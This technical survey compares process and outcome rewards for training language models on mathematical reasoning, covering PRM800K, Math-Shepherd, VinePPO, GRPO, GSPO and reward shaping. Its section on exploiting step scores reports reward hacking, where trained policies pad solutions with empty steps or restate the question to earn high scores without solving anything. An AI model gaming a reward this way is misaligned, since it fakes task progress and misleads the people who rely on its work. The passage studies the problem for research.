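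One argument for process supervision is that bad reasoning can still reach the right answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give the example of a problem about how many face masks someone uses in two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice on each outing. A model trained on final answers calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and reached the correct answer of 12. A program that checks only the answer would reward the whole solution.

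A single reward for a whole solution also doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) adds that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one failed provides little information.

### Two meanings of step credit

A step can receive credit for being correct or for raising the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose a policy has to calculate 99² − 98². Half the time it begins with "99² = 9,801", which commits it to squaring 98 and subtracting, and it then succeeds in 70% of attempts. Otherwise it begins with "(99 − 98)(99 + 98)" and succeeds in 90%. Its overall success rate is 80%. Both opening lines are correct, so a grader who checks only correctness would give them the same reward, even though the first lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points and the second raises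 it by 10.

Conversely, a policy may write a false line, notice the mistake and correct it, so the error hardly affects the result. If the aim is to raise the final reward, the advantage is the right measure of credit. Correctness also matters because a student or a scientist may need to rely on the reasoning as well as the answer.

Instructions to human labelers have often mixed correctness with progress. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, which could be a false statement or a step that the solution would have to undo to succeed. Lightman and colleagues asked for a positive label only if a step was correct and made progress. A correct step that made no progress was neutral. Early in that project, the labelers' choices determined how each solution continued, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps.

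### Process and outcome feedback in training

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate human-written solutions. Then, over several rounds, it generated its own solutions and learned to imitate the selected ones. Two versions wrote 96 candidate solutions per problem. One of them selected a solution with the correct answer, and the other selected the solution that an outcome reward model scored highest. A third version built its solution one step at a time, using a process reward model to choose among 96 candidates for each step.

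The table gives error rates as percentages. The first column is for a single solution, generated by always choosing the most likely token. The second is for the solution that a reward model scored highest out of 96. The last column is the share of correctly answered problems where the selected solution contained a reasoning error.

| Selection during training | Wrong answer, one solution | Wrong answer, best of 96 | Faulty reasoning |
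|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 41.1 | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| correct answer | 35.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| outcome reward model | 31.2 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| process reward model | 34.4 | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The process reward model gave no advantage over the outcome reward model, and was 3.2 points worse when the policy wrote only one solution. The differences in faulty reasoning are too small to interpret, because the outcome version's rate ranges from 0 to 6.8% depending on how one treats disagreements between annotators.

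But the outcome reward model may already have been scoring steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. The process reward model started from the outcome reward model's parameters and was trained on only 1,560 more solutions, so the experiment compared two rather similar models.

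The benefit of judging steps is clearer in how often the reasoning is sound. In another set of runs, the model was given five worked examples but wasn't trained on human-written solutions. Selecting solutions by their final answers left faulty reasoning in 12.4% of the correctly answered problems, compared with 5.5% when selecting them with the outcome reward model.

### Choosing among finished solutions

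Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more human labels and used harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions by a model based on GPT-4. They trained a process reward model to predict whether each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score a solution. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one step's probability falls to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions gave the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. This was better than choosing with an outcome reward model or taking a majority vote over the final answers.

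Lightman and colleagues measured how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. The experiment therefore didn't test credit assignment during training or show how a policy would change if it learned from the reward model's scores.

The main comparison in "Let's Verify Step by Step" is confounded by differences in training data. The process reward model was trained mostly on wrong solutions that earlier versions had rated highly, while the outcome reward model was trained on a much larger, unselected set. The paper therefore includes a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labelers. Three small reward models were trained on identical solutions. One received labels for each step, another received the large model's label for the whole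 solution, and the third received labels based on a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size.

The labels also stopped at the first mistake, so they added nothing to a whole-solution verdict when the solution was correct, and only the position of the first error when it was wrong. That information evidently helps a reward model learn, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to easier credit assignment, though later theoretical work disputes this explanation. They also suggest that Uesato and colleagues found little difference between process and outcome supervision because the earlier study had few step labels. In Lightman and colleagues' data, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

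### Labelling steps by sampling

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with labels computed from sampled continuations in *Math-Shepherd*. A language model called the completer receives a solution up to the end of a step and finishes it several times (eight in their main dataset), and a program checks the answers. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

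Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success after a step is 0.5, the standard error of the soft label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8}} \approx 0.18$$

The effect of a step is even harder to measure because it is the difference between two such estimates. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. With eight continuations before the step and eight after it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, two and a half times the effect. In about a quarter of cases, the step would appear to lower the chance of success. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 196 continuations at each point.

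Hard labels have a different problem, which is that more sampling makes a wrong step more likely to be labelled good. If a wrong step still has a 5% chance of leading to the right answer, at least one of four continuations will succeed 19% of the time, and at least one of eight will succeed 34% of the time. When Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations, but their accuracy fell as the number grew, while soft labels moved closer to the human judgements.

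Wang, Li and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, using their process reward model to give a reward at the end of each step. In the comparison runs, an outcome reward model gave one reward per solution. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Policy | Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | before training | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | solution | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | step | 73.2 | 21.6 |
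| Mistral-7B | before training | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Mistral-7B | solution | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Mistral-7B | step | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards did better in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Unlike the selection experiments, this is direct evidence about training. However, labeling each step required eight extra continuations. Both rewards also came from learned models, so the experiment doesn't show whether step rewards would outperform rewards from a program that checks the answer.

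### What sampled labels measure

Alibaba's Qwen team built process reward models this way and was disappointed with them. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the difference between two meanings of step credit. Continuations estimate the chance of future success, but the team wanted to know whether the current step was correct. These can differ because the model completing the solution can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

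One study compared reward models trained on labels from three sources, using two tests. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. The F1 score combines its accuracy on solutions with errors and solutions without them. In the second test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and the score is the average accuracy of its picks across seven benchmarks.

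| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| a language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| people (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset, but the worst for choosing solutions. A majority vote scored 66.2 at choosing solutions and beat all three. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test rewards any correct answer, however bad the reasoning, so a reward model can score higher by overlooking faulty steps. For the same reason, the success of Lightman and colleagues' model at choosing solutions is limited evidence that it judges steps well.

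Several published process reward models seemed to have shifted from scoring the steps to scoring the answer. In more than 40% of solutions, they gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which sampling and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting reward model was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the sampled labels.

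These flaws matter less for credit assignment than for judging correctness, because an advantage is itself a change in the chance of success. Sampled labels can still mislead a policy in training, because they are noisy and measure the completer's chance of success rather than the policy's. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines the two meanings by adding a discounted reward for the eventual answer to a score for the current step.

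### Rewarding progress

The chance of success after a step can be a poor reward for that step, even when the estimate is accurate. A step that lowers the chance from 0.90 to 0.85 would receive a reward of 0.85, while one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50 would receive 0.50. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding the change instead, which is −0.05 for the first step and +0.20 for the second.

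Whose chance of success should count? If it is the policy's own, the change is the step's advantage, which the policy gradient already uses. Adding it again as a bonus makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a second policy, the prover $\mu$, which tries to finish the solution before and after each step. The reward for step $a_h$, taken after the text $s_h$, becomes

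$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$$

The first term is the chance that the policy in training succeeds after the step, the second is the change in the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Each step gets a bonus only for its own progress. If the bonuses of later steps were added too, the intermediate chances would cancel, as they do when advantages are summed along the solution, leaving only the final result minus the prover's chance at the start.

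A very strong prover can't distinguish good steps from bad ones because it succeeds whatever the policy has written, and neither can a very weak one, because it fails everywhere. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with provers that make $K$ attempts and keep the best, so that a chance of success $p$ becomes $1 - (1 - p)^K$. If a step raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of success with four attempts rises from 0.34 to 0.59, a change of 0.25. With 32 attempts it rises from 0.966 to 0.999, a change of only 0.03.

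In reinforcement learning on MATH problems, policies with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters became over 7% more accurate with progress rewards than with an outcome reward model alone. They also reached the same accuracy in about a sixth as many training iterations, though this count leaves out the continuations needed to train the progress scorer. The smaller model was the best prover for both policies, even though they soon overtook it.

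Setlur and colleagues think progress rewards mainly improve exploration. When a solution fails, an outcome reward makes every step in it less likely, but a progress reward can still make a promising start more likely. In their tests, the policy trained on outcomes alone lost so much variety that, given 64 or more attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The policy trained on progress didn't have this problem.

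### Values from intermediate points

Setlur and colleagues changed the reward, so their gains might come from the prover's extra information. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) kept the outcome reward and changed only how PPO estimates advantages. At the end of each step, VinePPO has the policy write nine continuations of the text so far and uses their average reward, rather than a learned critic, to estimate the value at that point. A step's advantage is the change in estimated value from its start to its end, and every token in the step receives that advantage.

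The experiments used models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and than four methods that give all tokens in a response the same credit, including GRPO. It matched PPO's best result in about a third of the time on the smaller model and two-thirds of the time on the larger one, even though each update took up to five times as long. Because VinePPO and PPO differed only in their value estimates, this is the clearest evidence in favour of better step credit. The comparison with GRPO is less exact because both methods trained on 64 responses per question, but VinePPO also generated the extra continuations.

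The critic was less accurate than it appeared. It explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards, which is usually considered good, but when Kazemnejad and colleagues used it to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. They compared its estimates with the average reward of 256 continuations from each point. The critic's estimates were within 0.05 of that average no more than 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO's.

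VinePPO's estimates are accurate partly because few steps matter. Nine continuations can give an estimate of 4/9 or 5/9, but nothing within 0.05 of a true chance of 0.5. For the estimates to be accurate so often, most of the solutions must have already been almost certain to succeed or fail. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found directly that most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. These steps still contain many tokens, and their surprisal adds up whether or not they affect the answer.

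Nine continuations are also too few to measure a small effect reliably, as the Math-Shepherd example showed. VinePPO can train on such noisy estimates because they are right on average, so errors in different responses tend to cancel. Errors don't cancel this way when a critic consistently overrates bad positions, because the same mistake recurs in every update. Reducing the noise still helped VinePPO, whose accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from one to three to nine.

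### Training from shared beginnings

VinePPO uses its continuations only to measure credit. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also train on the continuations they generate. Their method takes a failed solution and generates four new endings from the start of one of its steps. It compares the endings with one another, as GRPO compares whole responses, and trains only on the new tokens. Any difference in outcome must come from what the policy wrote after the shared beginning.

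Choosing the right place to restart should greatly reduce the sampling needed. Samanta and colleagues prove this for an idealised algorithm that is given the points where the policy could do better. If a tenth of the points it reaches leave room for improvement, restarting there instead of at random reduces the samples their guarantee requires by a factor of 100. In practice these points are unknown, so they prompt the policy to find its first mistake and restart just before it.

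The experiments used two models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, trained on 400 olympiad problems and tested on ten benchmarks. Every method used about eight responses per prompt. Restarting at a random step did about as well as GRPO, but restarting at the mistake gave the best result on seven benchmarks for the larger model and six for the smaller one.

On olympiad problems, the kind used in training, the larger model scored 25.5%, compared with 25.0% for GRPO and 26.0% before any training. On physics questions it scored 45.5%, compared with 26.9% for GRPO, but with a standard deviation of about 12 points over three runs. It's hard to see why better credit for steps in olympiad solutions would help so much with physics and so little with olympiad problems.

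On programming problems, the method learned two to three times as fast as GRPO, although it was tested on the same problems with different checks. Samanta and colleagues used a stronger model to locate the first real mistake and found that the policy restarted too late about half the time, leaving the mistake in the shared beginning. At least one of the four new endings succeeded in 16.3% of these cases, compared with 28.7% when the beginning had no mistake.

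Restarts also have a theoretical advantage over learned scorers. Zhang shows that comparing two continuations gives an unbiased estimate of a step's effect if both begin from the same state and follow the same rules. A process reward model's score is only a proxy for that effect until someone checks it against real continuations.

### When policies exploit step scores

A scorer needs to be much more reliable for training than for choosing among solutions. Suppose a process reward model overrates a useless kind of step that appears in one solution in 1,000. When the model chooses among eight solutions per problem, the step will turn up in fewer than 1% of problems. In training, however, each high score makes the policy more likely to write that step again, so the step can become common.

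This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. Gao and colleagues saw it when the small model they trained filled its solutions with empty steps, and Setlur and colleagues saw it when they rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success. The prover could solve the problem from almost any starting point, so a step that merely restated the question earned a high reward without risk. The trained policies rephrased the question and never solved it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process reward models as the main reward for this reason, and *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) similarly finds that simple step scores tend to fail as training rewards.

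A scorer can also become less useful without any obvious hacking. Before reinforcement learning, using the *Math-Shepherd* reward model to choose among Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning, the reward model gave 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Mistral-7B had improved, but the reward model had not been trained on the kind of solutions Mistral-7B now wrote.

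One response is to replace learned scores with programs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back the weakness that verifiable rewards had removed, and proposes checking each operation against a formal description of its permitted inputs and outputs. *LeanPRM* (2026) still trains a model to judge the steps of written proofs, but bases its labels on the proof checker Lean. Such checks make it harder to earn a reward for a false step, but they don't measure progress, so a policy could still earn rewards for true statements that bring it no closer to the answer.

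## The view that one reward per response is enough

Any score for a token, phrase or step is an estimate of what that part contributed, and it can be noisy, biased or hard to produce. Some researchers conclude that one reward for the whole response is enough. They accept that some tokens matter far more than others, but argue that the final reward already reflects every token's contribution, and that averaging over many responses separates these contributions. On this view, the size of the unit being scored matters only because it affects how noisy, biased or hard to produce the estimates are.

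### Uniform credit is right on average

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which looks like a mistake when a single token decided the result. It matters less once the algorithm averages over many responses. Take again the policy that chooses equally often between factoring, which succeeds in 90% of attempts, and substitution, which succeeds in 10%. Suppose it also opens with "So" or "Thus" at random, and that this choice makes no difference. The policy succeeds half the time, so every token in a correct response has an advantage of 0.5 and every token in a wrong one has −0.5. The averages for factoring and for "So" are

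$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.4, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0$$

These are the true advantages of the two choices, although no single response revealed either of them.

Mishra and colleagues give the general argument. The final reward of a response that contains $y_t$ is a random sample whose mean is $Q(s_t, y_t)$, so using it in place of $Q$ adds noise but no bias. Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$ adds no bias either, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which token the policy chose:

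$$\mathbb{E}\left[b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = b(s_t) \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1, so encouraging every token equally has no effect on average.

The same argument shows that giving a token credit for rewards that arrived before it doesn't bias GRPO, contrary to their objection about tasks with rewards at several points. Those earlier rewards depend only on what came before the token, so they act as a baseline and make the gradient noisier without changing its average.

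GRPO does depart from the exact gradient in other ways. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$, or three-quarters for a group of four. With pass/fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction in which it pushes the policy. The original version also divides each response's update by its length, so a token in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens is discouraged half as strongly as one in a wrong response of 500. This length bias can be removed without finer rewards.

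### The price of averaging

Credit that is right on average helps only if there are enough responses to average over. After 100 responses that open with "So", the word's average credit has a standard error of 0.05, and reducing that to 0.005 would take 10,000 responses. Mishra and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on GSM8K using groups of two, four and eight responses, and the model learned faster with larger groups.

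A toy model shows when a finer score would be better. Suppose a response has 20 units, and the contribution $c_k$ of each one varies independently with a variance of 1. The outcome score is the sum of the contributions plus an error $e$, also with a variance of 1. For someone who wants to know the contribution of unit $j$, everything else in the score is noise:

$$R = c_j + \underbrace{\sum_{k \neq j} c_k + e}_{\text{variance } 19 + 1 = 20}$$

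A direct score for the unit is therefore more informative only if its error variance is below 20. This is easy to achieve, and gets easier as responses get longer, because a response with 200 such units would have a noise variance of 200.

The standard is harder to meet when the effort of judging is counted. If judging one unit takes as much effort as judging one response, scoring all 20 units in a response takes as much effort as scoring 20 outcomes. Averaging 20 outcomes that share the unit of interest reduces the noise variance from 20 to 1, so the unit score would need an error variance below 1. This calculation leaves out the work of writing the extra responses, which is often greater than the work of judging them when a program is the judge.

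Averaging doesn't remove bias. Suppose a unit score has an error variance of 1 but overrates one kind of unit by 0.5. After $n$ samples, its expected squared error for that kind of unit is $0.25 + 1/n$, compared with $20/n$ for the outcome reward.

| Samples | Outcome score | Unbiased unit score | Unit score with a bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 76 | 0.26 | 0.013 | 0.26 |
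| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.251 |

The biased score is much better at first, but the outcome is better after 76 samples. The bias does damage by overrating one alternative, as when a process reward model gives high scores to empty steps. A bias that raised the scores of all alternatives at a position equally would be harmless, since it would act as a baseline.

This model assumes that contributions add up, but one wrong step can ruin an otherwise sound proof. The model still fits the results of VinePPO, which outperformed methods with uniform credit while using the same outcome reward. Those results show that noise hurts training in practice, but they don't show that outcome rewards lack the necessary information.

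### Comparing outcome and process supervision in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, treat whether outcome rewards contain enough information as a statistical question. They compare two datasets of responses generated by the same fixed policy, one with a reward for every step and one with only the total for each response. Their method fits step rewards to the second dataset by least squares, choosing the reward function whose sums come closest to the recorded totals. An algorithm designed for step rewards can then use the fitted rewards.

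Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected reward according to the fitted function. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of responses, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant". The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover the behaviour of $\pi$. It is the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes a given step from a given state to how often the original policy did.

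The fitted step rewards may be wrong even when their totals are right. Suppose the function overrates a first step by 0.2 and underrates the second by 0.2. The errors cancel whenever those two steps occur together. If the data also combine the first step with other second steps, some totals will be off by 0.2 and the fit will correct the mistake. The proof extends this reasoning to long responses. When many different paths pass through the same state, the errors before and after it can't vary much without making some totals wrong.

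Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. They suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. This contradicts Lightman and colleagues' explanation that step labels help because they make credit assignment easier. But polynomial factors can be large. The number of responses the bound requires grows with $H^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and for 20 steps $H^3$ is 8,000. The true requirement may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't rule out a large practical advantage for step labels.

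The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover the new policy's behaviour. The last assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. Suppose each of 20 steps has two options, the original policy picks at random, and a better policy always picks the good option. If the state records only the current position, the original policy takes each good step half as often as the better policy does, and $C$ is 2. But a language model's state includes all the text so far, and the original policy makes all 20 good choices in only one of $2^{20}$ responses, so $C$ is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss direct preference optimization, a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Standard guarantees for process supervision use the same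 coefficient, so the comparison between the two still holds, but neither guarantee is useful when $C$ is this large.

In RLHF and RLVR, the policy also collects new data as it learns. For this case, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone with a polynomial number of attempts, under a related coverage condition. They also construct a two-step problem whose reward function has $d$ parameters. Learning from outcomes there takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$, while about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough with step rewards, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Outcome supervision is therefore sufficient for a broad class of problems, but not for all.

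### Step credit inside a group

GRPO already gives some credit to individual steps when responses in a group begin with the same words. Suppose three of four responses share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the fourth begins differently and receives 1. The group mean is 0.5. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the three copies of the opening have advantages of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which average −0.17. Scoring the opening by the average reward of its three continuations, 0.33, and subtracting the group mean gives the same number. GRPO therefore discourages the opening just as it would if a process reward model had estimated the opening's value from those three samples.

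Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that for every group of responses, the GRPO objective is identical to one that rewards each step with the average outcome of the responses that pass through it. They define steps by arranging the responses in a tree that branches wherever two of them first differ, and treating each stretch between branches as a step. The proof assumes that the loss weights every token in the group equally and that the algorithm makes one update per batch of responses.

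Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems to see how often responses share an opening. With six responses per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings, and with 36 per group, all 1,100 had at least one. These figures overstate the amount of step credit, because a group counts even if just two of its responses share only their first word. Once a response no longer shares text with any other, its implied step reward is just the reward for that whole response. Sullivan and Koller also measured the proportion of tokens in shared stretches, which grew as the model's outputs became more alike during training.

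They see a flaw in the hidden step rewards. A step's influence on the update is proportional to the number of responses that contain it, so the update strongly discourages a common opening with poor average results, even if one of its continuations is the best response in the group. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share its step. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 55.8% without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. A small Llama model gained 1.6 points in one setting and lost 0.2 in the other.

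However, GRPO's gradient is correct on average because it weights each step by its frequency, so λ-GRPO gives up some of that correctness. One of Sullivan and Koller's experiments shows why this can help. GPT-2 chose left or right four times. One path earned 1 point, the seven others with the same first move lost 1 point each, and the other eight paths earned 0.7 each. For a policy that chooses at random, the first move on the best path leads to an average reward of −0.75, so the exact gradient discourages it. In the last 50 training steps, GRPO never chose the best path, while λ-GRPO chose it 75% of the time. An unbiased gradient improves the current policy's average reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Exact step credit would have the same problem here.

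### Matching the update to the reward

GSPO extends the case for whole responses to the policy update. Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team developed it because GRPO sometimes collapsed irreversibly when training large models on long responses (*Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, 2025). To save computation, developers often split a batch of responses into several parts and update the policy after each one. By the second update, the policy has changed since it generated the responses, so the algorithm uses the ratio of new to old probabilities to correct for the difference.

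Zheng and colleagues object to GRPO's separate ratio for each token. Such a correction works by averaging over many samples, they argue, but each ratio comes from a single token, so it mostly adds noise that builds up over a long response. Their principle is that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". GSPO therefore gives the whole response one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

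$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If one token in a correct response of 1,000 tokens becomes three times as likely and the others don't change, GSPO's ratio for the response is $3^{1/1000} \approx 1.0011$. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the upper limit was 1.0004 for GSPO and 1.27 for GRPO, so GRPO would drop only that token from the update, while GSPO would drop the whole response. This explains how GSPO could exclude about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. GSPO still learned faster on mathematics and programming problems, which they take as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

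The benefit was clearest for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response changed after each update, which caused large swings in the token ratios. GRPO needed a workaround that stored and reused the old choices of experts, but GSPO trained stably without it.

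The stated reason for GSPO's success is less convincing than the results. In the example above, the whole response became three times as likely, so the exact correction would be 3, not 1.0011. Taking the geometric mean keeps the ratio stable but biases the correction. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether the correction matters. It trained a mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model with a close variant of GSPO, then removed the ratio from the update but kept the rule for excluding responses. The reward curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit may come from excluding responses whose probability has changed too much.

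GSPO also doesn't require uniform credit. If the policy hasn't changed since it generated the responses, all the ratios are 1 and GSPO's gradient is the same as the original GRPO's. Zheng and colleagues also describe a version for multi-turn conversations that keeps the response-level ratio but allows a different advantage for each token. Their results therefore support using the whole response as the unit for the ratio, but provide little evidence about the best unit for credit.

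Researchers were still using GSPO in 2026. *ACLArena* (2026) chose it for every stage of training a set of agents, citing its stability on long tasks. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that GSPO often needs limits so tight that they slow learning, and *HISPO* (2026) criticises it for treating a whole chain of reasoning as one unit.

### Paying out one score in instalments

A method can also keep the single score but divide it among the tokens. If the token rewards for each response add up to its original score, every policy has the same expected total reward as before, so the best policy stays the same. It also stays the same if the sum differs from the original score by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

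Reward shaping is a more general way to add intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. It takes any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, called a potential, and adds its change to the reward at each token:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel. If $\Phi$ is 0 for every finished response, the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_1)$, which depends on the prompt alone. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the added term must be $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Otherwise the policy would gain by collecting rewards early.

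Step scores that don't cancel can change which policy is best. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step with its advantage under any fixed policy preserves the best policy, because the advantages along a response add up, on average, to the difference in expected reward between the policy being trained and the fixed one. If each step is instead rewarded with the chance of success after that step, the best policy can change. In one of their examples, the policy that maximises those rewards has an expected reward at least a third of a point below the best policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports Setlur and colleagues' choice to reward progress.

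Redistribution can speed up learning without new human labels, for two reasons. The first is that it leaves PPO's critic less to predict. PPO reduces the weight of later rewards by a constant factor per token, commonly 0.95. Until the critic has learned to predict the final reward, a token 100 places before the end receives only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of it. Redistribution delivers part of the reward sooner, which helps even if every token gets the same amount.

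The second reason applies when the partial rewards reflect real contributions. An algorithm can credit each unit with only the rewards that arrive from that point on, which removes the noise from earlier units. In the toy model, if each unit's reward equalled its own contribution, the noise variance would still be 20 for the first unit but only 1 for the last, and the average across units would fall from 20 to 10.5.

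### Attention weights and prefix differences

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the reward model's score among tokens according to the model's attention. The model computes its score at the last token, drawing on the earlier tokens in different proportions, and these attention weights add up to 1. A token with a weight of 0.2 receives a fifth of the score. Obtaining the weights takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated them.

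The experiments compared this with a single final reward and with equal instalments. The table shows average reward during training, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | One final reward | Equal instalments | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, equal instalments produced 86% of the gain although they contain no information about which tokens mattered. The critic's error also fell sharply with attention weights, which fits the first explanation. On film reviews, equal instalments did worse than a single reward, so the choice of tokens seems to have mattered there. Attention weights are never negative, so if a response has a good score overall, even its worst phrase earns a positive reward.

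In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) allow rewards to be positive or negative. They reward each token with the change it makes to the reward model's score, much as Qiu and colleagues do for sentences, but without the learned weights. These changes add up to the score of the complete response minus the score of the prompt alone, so the best policy stays the same. For the question "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?", most of the reward goes to the word "Yes".

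Li and colleagues trained three models with PPO on a question-answering dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of each model before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Reward | Average score | GPT-4 wins | GPT-4 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | final | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | prefix differences | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | final | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | prefix differences | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
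| Qwen2.5-7B | final | 4.16 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | prefix differences | 4.50 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

Prefix differences raised the reward model's score for all three models, but GPT-4 evaluations showed a clear improvement only for the oldest. For the other two, wins and losses rose by similar amounts. Attention weights did worse than a final reward in this study, scoring an average of −0.43 for LLaMA-7B and 2.48 for Llama 3.

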